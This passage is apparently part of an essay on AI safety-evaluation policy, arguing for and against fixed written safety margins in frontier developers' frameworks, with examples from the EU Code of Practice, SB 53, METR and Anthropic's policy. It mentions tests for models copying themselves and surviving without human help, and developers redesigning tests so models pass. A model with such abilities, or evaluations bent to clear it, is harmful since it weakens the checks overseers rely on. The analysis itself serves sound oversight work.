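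Regulators have so far let developers choose the size of their safety margins. A developer can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that it complies with the AI Act, and must then give the EU AI Office a framework that meets certain criteria. The code requires a safety margin when a developer decides whether a risk is acceptable, and the margin has to allow for uncertainties such as weak elicitation. Because the developer chooses the margin's size, the AI Office can object to a missing margin more easily than to a small one.

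California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, and the state can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A company that does six weeks of elicitation has plainly broken its promise if it committed to eight, but not if it committed to "appropriate" elicitation. The law may therefore discourage developers from writing down exact margins. The maximum fine per violation is also half of what METR allowed for a single round of testing.

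### The case for writing the margin down

Shrinkage and the effort margin assume that errors in the estimates arise by chance. A developer that wants to release a model soon may also favour a low estimate, perhaps without noticing. In the worked model, two estimates of A that differ by a factor of 200 lead to recommendations up to 21 weeks apart. The developer could pick the lower estimate and cite a qualified expert in support, and no outsider could prove that estimate wrong.

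An outsider can check a fixed margin without settling what A is, by asking whether the testers spent the extra four weeks or whether safeguards applied from 40%. This accountability argument doesn't depend on the optimizer's curse. It would apply even if the loss estimates were fairly accurate, as long as the people making them had a stake in the result.

After a model fails a test, it is often sensible to pause and build a better one, since the first may have been too strict. But METR warned that developers could face "intense pressures" to build the new test so that the model passes.

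Even honest retesting lets more dangerous models through if it happens only after an alarm. Suppose each test wrongly clears a dangerous model 10% of the time, the errors are independent, and the developer trusts a second test whenever the first raises an alarm. The chance of clearing a dangerous model is then 10% + 90% × 10%, or 19%. Anthropic's first policy had a similar weakness. An alarm led to a thorough check of whether the test had been too conservative, but a pass didn't automatically lead to a check of whether it had been too easy. A written rule could require a check after either result.

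A company can still change a number after writing it down. Anthropic removed the sixfold buffer after 13 months, though it published the change and its reasons, which let critics respond. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that without a changelog, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a weaker commitment.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reads the 2026 policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and concludes that it depends on trusting the company. thezvi also reports the opposing view of Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the rewrite and thinks the earlier specific commitments were a mistake. Karnofsky's position resembles his view of charity estimates, but accountability matters more here because a developer gains from concluding that its model is safe, while GiveWell gained nothing from overrating a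 charity.

### The case against

All the numbers above are somewhat arbitrary. METR's $2 million comes from developers' budgets and Anthropic's factor of six comes from its testing schedule, so neither depends on the size of the expected harm.

Fixed rules can also cause false alarms. Anthropic's first policy called for stronger safeguards once a model succeeded on half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. In 2024, the company decided that this level of ability didn't require those safeguards, and made it a checkpoint for further testing instead. If that was right, the original rule would have imposed a heavy burden for little benefit. This is weak evidence of a false alarm, though, because the company that made the judgement would also have had to carry that burden.

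The other problem is that models differ. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers choose assessments to suit each model. They may start with part of a benchmark and run the rest only if the first scores come close to a level of concern. For a model well behind the frontier, they may just compare its scores with those of an earlier model they already consider safe. They run an expensive simulation of a whole attack only for the most worrying models.

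This avoids spending months testing harmless models, which is the main waste of fixed effort. However, if a poor prompt produces a low first score, testing may stop before anyone notices the problem. And if testers missed a capability in an earlier model, comparing a new model with it carries over the error. A fixed minimum amount of testing for every model would limit both problems, and developers could still add more where the first results justify it.

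Fixing the margin in advance doesn't remove the optimizer's curse if the people setting it rely on noisy loss estimates. Suppose a committee applies the plug-in rule to margins instead of weeks, estimating the loss under each of five effort margins and adopting the one with the lowest estimate. If all five are equally good, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of $0.2 million, the loss under the chosen margin will be, on average, about $0.23 million higher than estimated.

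The committee does have the advantage that it can average estimates over many models, which an evaluator who optimizes for each model can't. Averaging over 25 models shrinks the independent errors to a fifth, which reduces the overstatement to about $0.05 million. But averaging doesn't help with errors that all the models share. If the committee believes that elicitation uncovers capabilities twice as fast as it does, it will choose too small a margin and apply it to everyone.

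### Rules and practice

A published policy is good evidence of what a company has promised and when those promises changed, but much weaker evidence of what its testers do. For a year, Anthropic's policy included a commitment to a sixfold buffer that some of its tests were not designed to provide, as outsiders could learn from the company's own review. The 12 grades have the same limitation because they measure whether a policy contains a commitment, not whether the company keeps it.

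Companies can also be more cautious than their written rules require. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy had set no numerical margin, so a developer can evidently pause without one. But outsiders then have no agreed figure for judging whether the pause came soon enough or when it should end.

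Anthropic's policy provides for an outside review about once a year of whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the outcomes were good. Such a review would work well for a fixed effort or an effort margin, because a reviewer with access to the logs could count the weeks, tokens and techniques used in each test. To check whether the effort was enough, the reviewer would have to try to elicit the capability independently.
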